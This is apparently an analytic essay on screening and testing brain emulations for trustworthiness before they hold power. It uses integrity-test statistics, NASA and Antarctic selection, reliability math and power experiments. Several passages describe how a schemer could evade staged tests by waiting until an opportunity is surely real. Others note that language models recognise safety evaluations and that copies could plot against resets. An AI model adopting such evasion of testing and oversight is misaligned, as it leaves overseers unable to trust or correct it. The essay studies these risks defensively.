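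A better test would also be more useful to a selector with bad intentions. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label their opponents as psychopaths. A controller who wanted obedient emulations could likewise fail every candidate who seemed likely to refuse an order and cite "antisocial tendencies" as the reason. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how the test worked and who had failed it, but publishing those details would make the test easier to fake and expose the people who had failed.

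### What errors would cost

Any test will wrongly reject some good people and wrongly pass some bad ones. Suppose that a project has 1,000 candidates, of whom 20 would be unsafe with great power. A very good test catches 80% of the unsafe candidates and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. It rejects 16 unsafe people and 98 safe ones, leaving 4 unsafe people among the 886 who pass:

4 ÷ (4 + 882) ≈ 0.45%.

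If skilled faking cut the catch rate to 20%, 16 unsafe people would pass instead of 4, and they would make up 16 ÷ 898, or about 1.8%, of those who passed. Without any test, the share would be 2%, so the project's extensive testing would have barely reduced it.

The validity figures roughly indicate which case is more realistic. If trustworthiness and test scores both follow bell curves and the unsafe candidates are the least trustworthy 2%, a test would need a validity of about 0.75 to catch 80% of them while rejecting only 10% of the rest. With the same 10% rejected, a validity of 0.32, the overall figure for misconduct in Van Iddekinge and colleagues' analysis, would catch about 30%. A validity of 0.15, their figure for misconduct in employee records, would catch about 18% even if nobody had practised. The table's last column gives the chance that at least one of five templates drawn at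 random from those who passed would be unsafe.

| Share of unsafe candidates caught | Unsafe candidates who pass | Unsafe share of those who pass | Chance of at least one among five templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.45% | 2% |
| 30% | 14 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 16 | 1.8% | 9% |

An employer would worry about the 98 good people whom the test rejected. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners make the test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass. The Council called this choice unacceptable because catching spies this way may mean stalling or sacrificing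 the careers of many loyal people.

A project choosing five templates from 1,000 candidates could reject nearly all of them. A good person who failed would lose an opportunity but keep her job and reputation, if the project kept the results private. The selectors could therefore set the pass mark so high that 90% of the safe candidates would fail. If the four unsafe people who passed the 80% test had been lucky, they would almost certainly fail at the higher mark.

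But if they had passed by faking perfect answers, the higher bar would make things worse. All four would clear it, along with only 98 safe candidates. The unsafe share would rise to 4 in 102, or 3.9%, nearly twice what it was before any testing, and the chance that five templates would include at least one unsafe person would be about 18%. A higher bar helps only when unsafe people pass by chance, because choosing the top scorers favors anyone who is good at faking answers. It would be safer to use the questionnaires only to remove people with poor scores, then rely on evidence that is harder to prepare in advance, and draw the templates at random from those who remain.

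The Council had similar concerns about people who train to beat a polygraph, particularly serious spies with the motive and resources to do it. It also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. That might be the greatest danger of screening templates, because a project that believed it had found trustworthy people might see less need to limit what they could do.

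### Is there a stable character to measure?

All of this assumes that people have characters stable enough to test. *Situationists* argue that behaviour depends much more on circumstances than most people think. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another. In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In the best-known version, most went to the highest level when an experimenter told them to continue.

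The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that such results leave little reason to believe in character traits as people ordinarily understand them. He thought we credit a person's honesty for acts that almost anyone would have done in the same circumstances. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris argued more moderately that people do have stable traits, but narrow ones tied to particular kinds of situation. A scientist might be reliably honest about her data in a laboratory where colleagues check it, without being honest in general. If Doris is right, selectors could learn very little from her research record about how she would behave in command of a thousand copies of herself.

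Psychologists already had a partial answer. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anyone, just as a single question is a poor exam, and that behaviour becomes much more predictable when researchers average over many occasions. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that honesty in any one situation correlates at only *r* = 0.2 with honesty in any other. The correlation between a person's average over *k* situations and her average over another *k* is then

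*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For 25 situations this is 5 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.86, so a long record would be a good guide to someone's usual conduct. But the same record would correlate at only 0.42 with what she did in one new situation, and no longer record could raise that above 0.45. Averaging would help a project predict whether an emulation would do its daily work honestly, but it would help much less with a single decision that mattered more than all the others, such as whether to hand back control at the end of a term. The calculation also assumes that the new situation is of the same general kind as the old ones, which may not be true of extreme power.

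Some defenders of character accept the experiments but say they show only that real virtue is rare. A substantial minority of Milgram's volunteers refused to go on, and a project that needs five people out of thousands could look for people like them. This is a good reply to Harman, because the right people may exist, but it doesn't help selectors recognise them in advance. Personality scores failed to do that with the Stanford guards.

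Like most psychologists now, Althaus and Baumann think behaviour depends on both personality and situation. They think extremist ideologies have probably shaped history more than leaders' personalities have, but they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. Such comparisons suggest that personality matters too, though the three men also ruled in different circumstances, and Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who turned out to be murderous.

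If both matter, selectors should give less weight to a candidate's general reputation for honesty and more to the circumstances in which she earned it. Ten years of good conduct in an office with auditors would count for less than one year in which she had authority over people who couldn't leave, worked far from anyone who could check on her, and could have hidden what she did.

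## What does selecting astronauts and polar crews teach?

Astronauts and Antarctic winter crews live for months where nobody can easily reach them, and any one of them could endanger all the others. Space agencies and polar programmes have selected people for character as well as skill for more than sixty years. A project choosing people to emulate could learn from their methods and from how the people they selected later behaved.

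### How NASA chooses astronauts

NASA (2025) picked its latest ten astronaut candidates from more than 8,000 applicants. Picano and Holland (2024), in *Behavioral Health and Performance*, describe NASA's two-part psychological assessment. The *select-out* part removes applicants with a disqualifying mental illness. An examiner gives each applicant a structured psychiatric interview, uses written tests to decide what else to ask about, and makes a recommendation to NASA's Aerospace Medical Board.

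In the *select-in* part, assessors look for people who would do well in space, on the assumption that a healthy person can still be a danger to a crew. NASA asked astronauts who had flown long missions what the work demanded, and drew up a list of competencies from their answers. The list includes controlling one's emotions, recovering from stress, working in a team, living considerately in a small group, showing good judgement, adapting, and both leading and following. Assessors interview applicants about these competencies. Since 2013 they have also watched applicants do exercises alone, in teams, and in teams with no appointed leader, and they collect ratings from the applicants' peers. They then rate each applicant's suitability from 1 to 5 and give the rating to the selection board as advice.

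NASA began screening astronauts for mental illness long before it rated their suitability for long missions. *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* (Dev, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), NASA's latest review of the evidence on astronauts' mental health, dates the screening to 1959. NASA standardised it only in 1989, according to the review, which relies for this partly on a 1994 history of astronaut selection by Patricia Santy, a psychiatrist and former NASA flight surgeon. In the early shuttle years, examiners mainly looked for illness. They began rating suitability for long missions in 1998, when NASA was preparing for six-month stays on the International Space Station.

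The ten new candidates must train for nearly two years before they can fly. Candidates take classes in managing stress and conflict, and practise on wilderness expeditions, where instructors can see how they treat each other when cold and tired.

### How well does it work?

The exercises changed many of the assessors' verdicts. Over two rounds of selection, NASA judged 15 finalists to be low in suitability, and Picano and Holland report that the preliminary interviews had missed nine of them. This fits the finding in ordinary hiring that a sample of the work is usually a better guide than a general trait. But the interviews were compared with NASA's final ratings, which the exercises had helped to determine. The 15 never went to space, so those ratings could not be checked against their behavior there. The result is evidence that interviews and exercises often disagree, but it supports the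 exercises only indirectly.

NASA can't easily find out which is right, because it has chosen nobody with a low rating since 2004, and in each of the last four rounds at least three-quarters of those chosen had high ratings. Dev and colleagues know of no study that compares astronauts' personalities with an objective measure of their performance. Without one, as Santy pointed out, it is hard to say what the "right stuff" is. The National Academies complained that NASA restricted outside researchers' access to the psychological data they would need, which left mostly anecdotes.

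The existing studies rely on ratings by colleagues and supervisors. In one from 1994, agreeable astronauts got better ratings for leadership, technical skill, getting on with others and overall performance. Those who were more open to new experience got worse ratings on most of these. Conscientiousness, which may be much of what integrity tests measure, made no clear difference.

NASA's best evidence for its astronaut selection is its safety record. Dev and colleagues report that no career astronaut has had a behavioural emergency in flight, meaning a breakdown serious enough to incapacitate someone and badly disrupt the mission. On the 89 shuttle flights up to January 1998, doctors recorded 34 psychological symptoms, most often anxiety and annoyance. Those flights add up to about 4,440 person-days in space, or twelve years, which a single emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would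 live through in about four and a half days.

The number of people is small too. Picano and Holland give ratings for 91 people whom NASA selected between 1998 and 2021. Suppose that none of them ever did anything seriously wrong, and compare this with the earlier example in which 2% of candidates were unsafe. If selection did nothing to remove such people, the chance of a clean record would be

0.98⁹¹ ≈ 16%.

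If selection cut the unsafe share to 0.45%, as the very good test in that example did, the chance of a clean record would be about 66%. A clean record would be some evidence that selection worked, but a useless method would produce the same record by luck about one time in six. This also assumes that an unsafe person would have had both a reason and an opportunity to do harm, and few astronauts have either.

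Payload specialists, the scientists and engineers who flew on the shuttle to run a particular experiment, are a useful comparison because they did not go through astronaut selection. One of them, Taylor Wang, had trained for two years for an experiment that failed on the second day of his flight in 1985. When mission control refused him time to repair it, he said he was "not going back" to Earth. The crisis ended when his crewmates took over some of his other work so that he could attempt the repair.

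More payload specialists than astronauts have reported psychological difficulties in flight, as one would expect if NASA's selection and training worked. But Dev and colleagues suggest that astronauts may have been less willing to report problems, because an astronaut who admitted to one might never fly again. Payload specialists rarely flew twice, so they had little to lose by being honest.

### Winters in Antarctica

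Antarctic stations have provided much larger samples. In *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments*, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues studied 657 American men who wintered there between 1963 and 1974. US Navy psychologists and psychiatrists had already judged all of them fit to go. Before leaving, the men answered questionnaires about their backgrounds, their personalities and what they wanted from other people. At the end of the winter, each man named the five colleagues who were best at their jobs, the five who were calmest and the five who were easiest to get along with. Supervisors also rated the men.

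Everything the researchers knew about the men beforehand, together with crew size and the harshness of the station, explained between 9% and 17% of the variation in how well the men did. That is equivalent to a correlation of 0.30 to 0.41, about as high as the better figures for integrity tests. Selectors could not have predicted performance this well from information about the men alone, because part of the correlation came from the stations. A formula fitted to one group also tends to do worse on the next. But the Navy had already turned away the least suitable men, which would have hidden some of the value of screening.

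In *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues concluded that "few, if any, traits" usefully predict how someone will perform over an Antarctic winter. Questionnaires filled in during the winter predicted performance better than those filled in beforehand. Among 119 men and women who wintered in 1989, only depression before they left independently predicted depression late in the winter. Palinkas and his co-authors think that isolation affects behaviour more than stable traits do, and that the ways people cope with stress at home may not work at a station.

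Some traits that most employers want were a disadvantage. Men who cared a lot about order came across as less stable, and men with a strong need to achieve were harder to get along with. The researchers think this is because equipment kept breaking and supplies went missing, so the men who lowered their expectations did best. *Antarctic Space Analog Program*, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues' final report on the grant that funded the work, accordingly describes the ideal candidate as having a low need for achievement and order. Yet Dev and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that conscientious people perform *better* in such places. They seem to have misread a sentence in which "low" applies to several traits in a row. The original team also contradicted itself, because the companion paper reports that highly motivated men got worse ratings as leaders, while the grant report recommends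 highly motivated leaders.

Specialists who have studied the subject for decades made these mistakes, in a setting that people can observe directly. A project that took its selection criteria from ordinary jobs or spaceflight would have no such chance to discover that a trait it wanted was harmful in an emulation.

Choosing good individuals also didn't guarantee a good group. Some crews held together around a common core while others split into cliques, and Palinkas and colleagues found that the members' average personality did not predict which. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, researchers followed one team through a ten-month winter with wearable sensors and repeated questionnaires. Subgroups formed, relations became strained, and people grew more suspicious of each other despite living close together.

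National programmes still disagree about how much testing is worthwhile. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* studied crews at the French-Italian station Concordia, who had medical and psychiatric screening and two days of psychological training before they left. Britain's programme has instead relied on interviews, a general medical examination and the judgement of experienced Antarctic staff.

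### When screened people fail

Lisa Nowak became an astronaut in 1996 and flew on the space shuttle in 2006. In February 2007 she drove from Houston to Orlando and attacked a woman she saw as a rival for another astronaut's affection. According to Scientific American's *Mental Health in Outer Space*, she was reportedly diagnosed with a brief psychotic disorder and major depression, among other conditions. Santy publicly accused NASA of tending to deny that behavioural problems among astronauts mattered much.

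Within days of Nowak's arrest, NASA's administrator ordered a review of astronauts' health care. Nowak had passed her psychological test at selection, eleven years earlier. The resulting report, NASA's *Report to the Administrator* (2007), recommended assessing every astronaut's psychological health annually, because people and their circumstances change and a test taken at selection becomes a less reliable guide over time.

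In October 2018, an engineer at Russia's Bellingshausen station stabbed a colleague, who survived. Both men had lived at the small station for months.

The most recent case began in February 2025, when a team of nine left for SANAE IV, South Africa's Antarctic base, where they were to stay until December. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* reported that officials heard on 27 February that one of them had allegedly assaulted the base leader. A newspaper later published an email from a frightened team member and reported an alleged death threat. According to Polar Journal, officials said the cause was that the leader had wanted to reschedule a task that depended on the weather.

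The government department that runs the base said that "all was in order" when the ship sailed on 1 February. Its statement, reproduced in SAnews' *Zero-tolerance for misconduct on SA Antarctica base* (2025), added that the man had apologised in writing and had "willingly participated in further psychological evaluation". "Further" implies an earlier evaluation, which the department did not describe. Counsellors in South Africa spoke to the team almost every day, and the department began disciplinary proceedings.

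Screening may not have been what failed. According to Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025), the email's writer claimed that people had raised concerns about the man while the ship could still have taken him home. The department said nothing had happened by then that required his return. If the email was accurate, colleagues noticed within a few weeks a problem the selectors had missed, and the people in charge did not act on it.

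In each of these cases, someone lost control in front of witnesses and had little to gain by it. Selectors who screen for emotional stability are trying to prevent this, and they find out when they fail, but a patient schemer would look to them like a success.

### Checking people after they are chosen

NASA began the annual assessments in October 2008. A flight surgeon who is also a psychiatrist talks to each astronaut for half an hour about sleep, workload, family, colleagues and plans. Astronauts with a mission ahead have three more interviews in the year before launch. On the space station they take a short test of memory and attention every month and have a private video call with a psychologist or psychiatrist every two weeks, usually for 15 to 20 minutes. They have three more interviews after they return.

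All of this depends on astronauts' willingness to talk. Dev and colleagues note that some withhold information that might keep them from flying, just as applicants hide things that might keep them from being selected. The calls from the space station are confidential, which probably helps. An emulation would have much more to fear from answering honestly if an operator could delete or reset her for what she said.

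The United States also keeps checking the people who handle its nuclear weapons. Under the military's Personnel Reliability Program, commanders review a candidate's background, medical history and past conduct before assigning nuclear duties, and continue these reviews for as long as the person has those duties. Supervisors and colleagues must report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, and people must also report their own problems. A commander who has doubts about someone can suspend them at once, without first proving wrongdoing. Because a person can become unreliable after passing the original screening, the program doesn't rely on that screening alone.

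Reporting by colleagues works only if the colleagues aren't taking part in the misconduct themselves. In 2014, the US Air Force announced that dozens of nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on routine knowledge tests, or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. They were all in the reliability program. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident while looking into drug use. A team of copies of one person might be especially prone to this kind of shared misconduct and silence.

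An emulation's speed would also make continuing assessment difficult. If the emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, a psychologist would have to call it every twenty minutes to match the frequency of NASA's calls, and one call lasts about that long. Continuing assessment would therefore work only if the emulation slowed down for it or the assessors were also fast, and someone would have to choose and check any fast assessors.

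### Good crew members with little power

NASA selects astronauts for competencies that help them live together in a small space and carry out a mission. The competency closest to benevolence is consideration for others, which NASA assesses among colleagues of similar standing who can complain. An applicant never has to show how she would treat people who depended on her completely, or whether she would give up command if nobody could make her.

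Ratings by colleagues could even favour the wrong people. In the Antarctic crews, the men whom others saw as leaders tended to have a stronger need to control people, and Palinkas and colleagues recommended choosing mission leaders who had that need. It may well be useful in a station leader who goes home after a year, but it would be worrying in a template. Agreeableness, which went with good ratings among astronauts, has the opposite risk, since a very agreeable emulation might go along with a controller she ought to refuse.

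Some shuttle commanders did not rely on character alone when one person could kill the whole crew. On the early shuttles, anyone could open the side hatch in orbit by turning a handle, which would have let out all the air. When Brewster Shaw commanded a flight in November 1985 with Rodolfo Neri Vela, a Mexican payload specialist he did not know well, he padlocked the hatch in case Neri Vela "might flip out or something". Shaw later called him a "great guy". In 1991, Bryan O'Connor put a combination lock on the hatch on his flight, although he had trained with the two payload specialists aboard for two years.

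The locks cost almost nothing, and they worked whether or not the commanders had judged their passengers correctly. But they did not protect the crew from the commander, who could still open the hatch. Similarly, restricting what emulations could do would not protect people from the controller, who could lift the restrictions.

Even a commander in orbit has had little power beyond the spacecraft. Dev and colleagues write that the crew of the last Skylab mission, in the 1970s, stopped work to protest having too little control over their schedule, though other accounts dispute that this was a strike. At most, the three men quarreled over working hours with the agency that employed them, and they still had to come home to it.

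A mission to Mars would be a closer comparison. It could last three years, with no possibility of rescue, and messages could take up to 22 minutes each way. The crew would have to make many decisions that mission control makes now, so NASA would be giving them more authority while being less able to check on them. NASA classes the behavioural risk of such a mission as high, compared with moderate for six months on the space station. But a Mars crew would have to come home before its food ran out, while emulations who controlled their own computers and power supply might never have to give up their authority.

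## What could be learned by testing the emulation itself?

Operators could test an emulation repeatedly from the same saved state, which is impossible with a biological person because each test changes them. They could put one copy in a staged situation, record what it did, and then start another copy that remembered nothing of the first trial. For example, one copy might find an unguarded bank account, and another might get an illegal order from somebody it trusted.

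In 2010, Shulman proposed testing emulations to find out where their loyalties lie. He would combine psychological tests and staged situations with direct observation of the running software. Copies started from the same saved state begin with the same motives, so what testers learned about some copies would at first apply to the rest.

Salamon sees repeated testing as a way to make an emulation predictable in a given role. She compares this to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Such a structure can make people's behaviour predictable even when the people themselves are not. She presents the panopticon as dystopian and grants that moral objections might prevent such testing.

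Testing would matter most if the emulation differed from its template. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) warns that the first useful emulations may resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers have gradually altered more than faithful copies of well-chosen people. He argues that such emulations, under human supervision, could still speed up research a great deal. But a good reference from the template's former employer would be nearly worthless as evidence about them.

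Testers would first need to check how closely the emulation resembles the original person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose doing this with a large battery of tests, and say that a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. Most of the tests they describe measure abilities such as memory, language and planning, so an emulation could match the original person on all of them and still be less honest.

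### What a clean record would prove

Suppose testers stage 3,000 temptations and the copies behave well in every one. Assume that the trials are independent and that the situations are a fair sample of those the emulation will meet at work. If she would really fail in one situation out of 1,000, the chance of a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The testers could therefore be 95% confident that her failure rate is below about 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give doctors a shortcut for this calculation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the upper limit on its probability is about 3 ÷ *n*. They wanted surgeons to remember this when colleagues reported complication rates of zero.

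A large team of fast copies could soon make a million decisions, so even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures. The table shows how the limit falls with more trials. The last column applies if each trial lasts one subjective day and a single emulation running at 1,000 times human speed does them one after another.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million decisions | Calendar time |
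|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 30 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 8 years |

Engineers have used the same reasoning to test software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) reports that the reactor's owner needed 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure to be 99% confident that the software would fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. That target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler backup system that used no software. An emulation that controlled its own computers might have no such backup.

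A clean record says even less about the distant future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that an observer who starts with no opinion, and then watches a system run for some time without failing, should give even odds that it will run for as long again. The chance of a longer clean run is the past run divided by the past and future runs together. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of a million more is

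3,000 ÷ 1,003,000 ≈ 0.3%.

The figure is so low because the observer began knowing nothing. Selectors who already had good reasons to trust someone could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons, not the test.

It would also be a mistake, though a tempting one, to keep testing until somebody passed. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system allowed to retake the same test will eventually pass, however unreliable it is. They would make the next test longer after an early failure. If the reactor software failed on its 1,000th emergency, it would need 5,635 clean runs after the repair, more than the original test required. A project with many saved states could make the same mistake without repairing anything. If it tested twenty of them, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would complete 3,000 trials without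 a failure. A controller who wanted an emulation that would obey illegal orders could use the same search to find one.

### What counts as a trial

All these figures depend on the trials being independent. Littlewood and Wright call this an idealisation, though a reasonable one for a reactor, because emergencies are far apart and the system keeps no memory of the last one. Resetting an emulation after each trial would likewise erase its memory of that trial. But running one scene 3,000 times would not amount to 3,000 independent trials. If the software contained no randomness, every copy would do exactly the same thing, and the testers would learn no more than they would from a single run.

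Testers would need 3,000 different situations that resembled the emulation's future work. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. Testers would therefore learn little about how an emulation would behave in charge of an army by giving it 3,000 chances to steal petty cash.

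Because copies of one person start out so alike, many of them could also fail at once if they faced the same bad situation at the same time.

Faster computers would make long tests practical. A hundred machines could finish the three million trials in the table in about a month. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that as testing gets easier, the main doubt becomes whether the test's set-up can be trusted and whether each result is judged correctly. Everyone accepted that the reactor's testers could tell whether a shutdown had worked, but an emulation's testers would have to decide whether each piece of advice was honest. If the emulation hid a subtle flaw in a design and the testers missed it, they would record a success.

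### Would she know it was a test?

Resetting the emulation would stop copies from learning from earlier trials, but every copy would remember agreeing, before the scan, to be tested. A copy that met an unusually convenient temptation would therefore have good reason to suspect that the testers had arranged it.

An honest person would behave much the same if she suspected a test, but a patient schemer could pass these tests as she could pass a questionnaire. She wouldn't have to recognise every test, because she could pass up any opportunity that might be one and wait until she was sure an opportunity was real. Linssen and Koene note that people may fake their answers and that good tests can measure inconsistency and exaggeration, but someone who behaved perfectly throughout would show neither.

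Since 2025, several AI developers have reported the problem that language models sometimes recognise a safety evaluation and mention it in their written reasoning. An emulated adult who had agreed to be tested would have much more information with which to recognise a test.

An emulated person's uncertainty about whether she is being tested could still be useful. If testers staged 3,000 temptations for every real one and she could not tell them apart, she should put the chance that any given temptation was real at one in 3,001, and she might then behave well in the real one too. But her good behavior would not be evidence of good character, because it would come from deterrence, which would stop working once she had enough power to be safe from the testers.

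Extreme power would also be very hard to stage. Testing whether an emulated person would take a bribe requires one convincing actor, but testing how she would rule a country requires millions of people who respond as real subjects would. Simple programs playing those subjects might not fool her, and emulated people might really suffer under her rule. Such power is dangerous because nobody can take it back, but during a test the operator always can. The operator could only try to convince her that her power was permanent, and she would probably become more suspicious the more power she seemed to have.

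### Looking inside the software

Direct observation might work even if the emulation is acting. An operator could record every simulated neuron as it fired, which no instrument can do in a living person. But the recordings would be hard to interpret. Linssen and Koene say that researchers cannot yet, in general, decode the firing of neurons into meaning. They still expect outsiders to find it comparatively easy to access an emulation's memories and thoughts, because all of its brain activity would be available to future decoding tools. They treat this access as a threat to privacy, but testers would want it.

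Emulations might help researchers develop the missing science. They could start two copies from the same state, ask one to lie about a playing card and the other to tell the truth, and compare the recordings. But lying on request is very different from hiding a plan for years. There may also be nothing to find in someone who sincerely means to give up power at the end of her term but changes her mind only when the day comes.

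### How long would the result last?

The tests would describe the emulation's saved state, and she would begin to change as soon as she started work. Moving from a body to a computer might also change her. Linssen and Koene expect the move to shift people's personalities, desires and goals, and suggest that this could be a reason to test an emulation immediately after the upload, before it has had time to adjust. Testing then would make the comparison with the template cleaner but reveal less about the person who later did the job.

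Shulman's solution is for copies to consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values diverge. If each trial lasted a subjective week, each copy could also work for a week and then be replaced by a fresh one. In a more extreme thought experiment, a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's talent runs at enormous speed and returns to her saved state every subjective hour, passing on only a written library.

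The resets would leave little time for power to corrupt her, but also little time for her to think. If each copy left notes that took an hour to read, the forty-first copy would spend its whole forty-hour working week reading unless somebody condensed them. The notes would also expose each copy to material the testers had never tried on her. A copy that had come to resent the resets could leave behind a plan for ending them, and the next copy might find it persuasive.

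Testers could instead run longer trials. At 1,000 times human speed, a trial of fifty subjective years would take eighteen days. Three thousand such trials would show much more about how she changes over time, but they would add up to 150,000 subjective years.

### The copies in the tests

If emulations are people, that would be 150,000 years of human life spent being deceived. Linssen and Koene report that there is no agreement on an emulation's moral status or on which mental capacities would determine it. A project would have to decide how to treat the copies before anyone knew whether they could suffer.

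The template could give consent before the scan, and each copy would remember having given it. Shulman thinks that some people would sincerely accept deletion. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. He notes that the survey didn't ask about copies who exist side by side. On some views of identity, deleting a copy and restarting from last night's snapshot is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Other people might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier might, knowing that other copies would carry on their life's projects.

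The comparison with a forgotten night is much less convincing for a long trial. After fifty years in a staged world, a copy would have friends and work that the template never had, and might no longer accept a promise made before the trial. Unlike an ordinary research volunteer, it could leave only if the operator let it. Linssen and Koene consider an emulation who is suffering and asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. They compare this to euthanasia and expect operators to differ over whether to allow it.

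A copy that asked to go on living would be a harder case. If the project deleted it anyway, the copy's consent would have meant very little. If the project let every such copy live, it might soon have to support thousands of them. The project could store their states and promise to restart them one day, but the copies would have no way to enforce the promise.

Some tests would also have to cause suffering, because testers can't learn how an emulated person behaves when terrified without terrifying her. Resetting her afterward would keep the next copy from remembering the test, but the tested copy would still have suffered. Testers could use short, mild tests, such as offering her a bribe or leaving a file unlocked instead of threatening her with death, but these would reveal the least about how she would behave with great power and much to lose.

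Before the scan, each candidate would have to agree that testers may lie to thousands of her copies, frighten them and delete them. These terms would add to the adverse selection among volunteers, because kind and careful people might well refuse them.

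## Does gaining power change how people behave?

Powerful people often behave badly, and there are three common explanations: power may attract people who were already bad, reveal faults they had no earlier chance to show, or change people for the worse.

Each explanation calls for a different precaution. If power attracts the wrong people, a project can change how it recruits the people it emulates. If power reveals existing faults, testers might find those faults by giving a candidate's copies some power and watching what they do. If power changes people, the project would have to limit how long each copy holds power.

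Observing powerful people seldom shows which explanation is right. Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self* describes a German study that compared 76 prisoners convicted of serious white-collar crimes with 150 managers who had not gone to prison. The prisoners were more narcissistic. They may have sought jobs where they could steal, or stolen only when a job gave them the chance, or become narcissistic after years of getting their way.

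### Telling the explanations apart

If researchers choose at random who gets power, the people with and without it start out alike on average, so a later difference between them can't come from who wanted the role. But random assignment doesn't control for who volunteers for the study. The Stanford prison experiment chose its guards at random from a group of male volunteers who may have been unusual to begin with.

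Assigning power by lottery can't show whether power changes people's character or reveals it, because the people who receive power would behave worse in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to keep someone's power constant for a long time and then take it away.

| If power mainly... | People given power at random | While power stays constant | After power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
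| attracts bad people | behave like everyone else | no trend | no difference |
| reveals existing faults | behave worse at once, if they have the faults | no trend | old conduct returns |
| changes people | behave worse, perhaps after a delay | conduct keeps getting worse | some of the harm lasts |

### Experiments with real power

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers on a simulated task. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while the other half could only persuade them. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis gave every supervisor the same reports of satisfactory output. Supervisors with formal powers tried more often to influence the workers and rated their work lower. They also tended to credit their own control for the workers' effort, and preferred to keep their distance from the workers. Each group had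 only 14 people, and the experiment seems never to have had a large modern replication.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), used bigger samples and real money. They define power by how many people a leader can affect and how many choices the leader has. From 478 students at a Swiss business school, they picked 162 leaders at random and made the rest followers. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points worth money. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more but cost the followers 60 in total, so the group lost overall. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 more and cost the followers 180. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish option.

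| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each, in three stages of five. Seventy-two leaders, chosen at random, got two extra followers in the second stage and the 150-point option in the third. The other 96 had one follower and three options throughout.

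Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option. Extra power made these leaders much more likely to take that option anyway. In the last two stages, 81% of those with extra power chose it at least once, compared with 53% of those without.

### Did the leaders change?

Because Bendahan and colleagues assigned power at random, attraction can't explain their results. They think that power weakens guilt. In their model, a leader weighs

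money received − *g* × (amount taken beyond what the group accepts as fair),

where *g* is how much guilt the leader feels for each extra point. They assume that *g* falls as power rises, which would be a real change in the person.

But a leader with constant values could behave the same way. Suppose that taking an unfair share of any size makes her feel as bad as losing 80 points would. She would refuse a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150. The larger option would reveal that she was already willing to act unfairly for a large enough gain, without changing her values. Extra followers could have a similar effect, because they spread the loss. A single follower loses 60 points to the selfish option, whereas three lose 20 each. A leader who mainly dislikes leaving anyone badly off would find it much easier to choose that option with three followers.

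The results of the second experiment fit this explanation fairly well. The estimated chance that a leader made all five decisions in a stage selfishly rose from 20% to 25% when the extra followers arrived, though this rise could be due to chance. It reached 39% when the 150-point option appeared. Among leaders whose power did not grow, it stayed between 13% and 15%, so time alone had no visible effect on them. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that corruption may grow gradually, but their experiment can't show whether it does, because they never kept the greater power constant for longer or took it away again.

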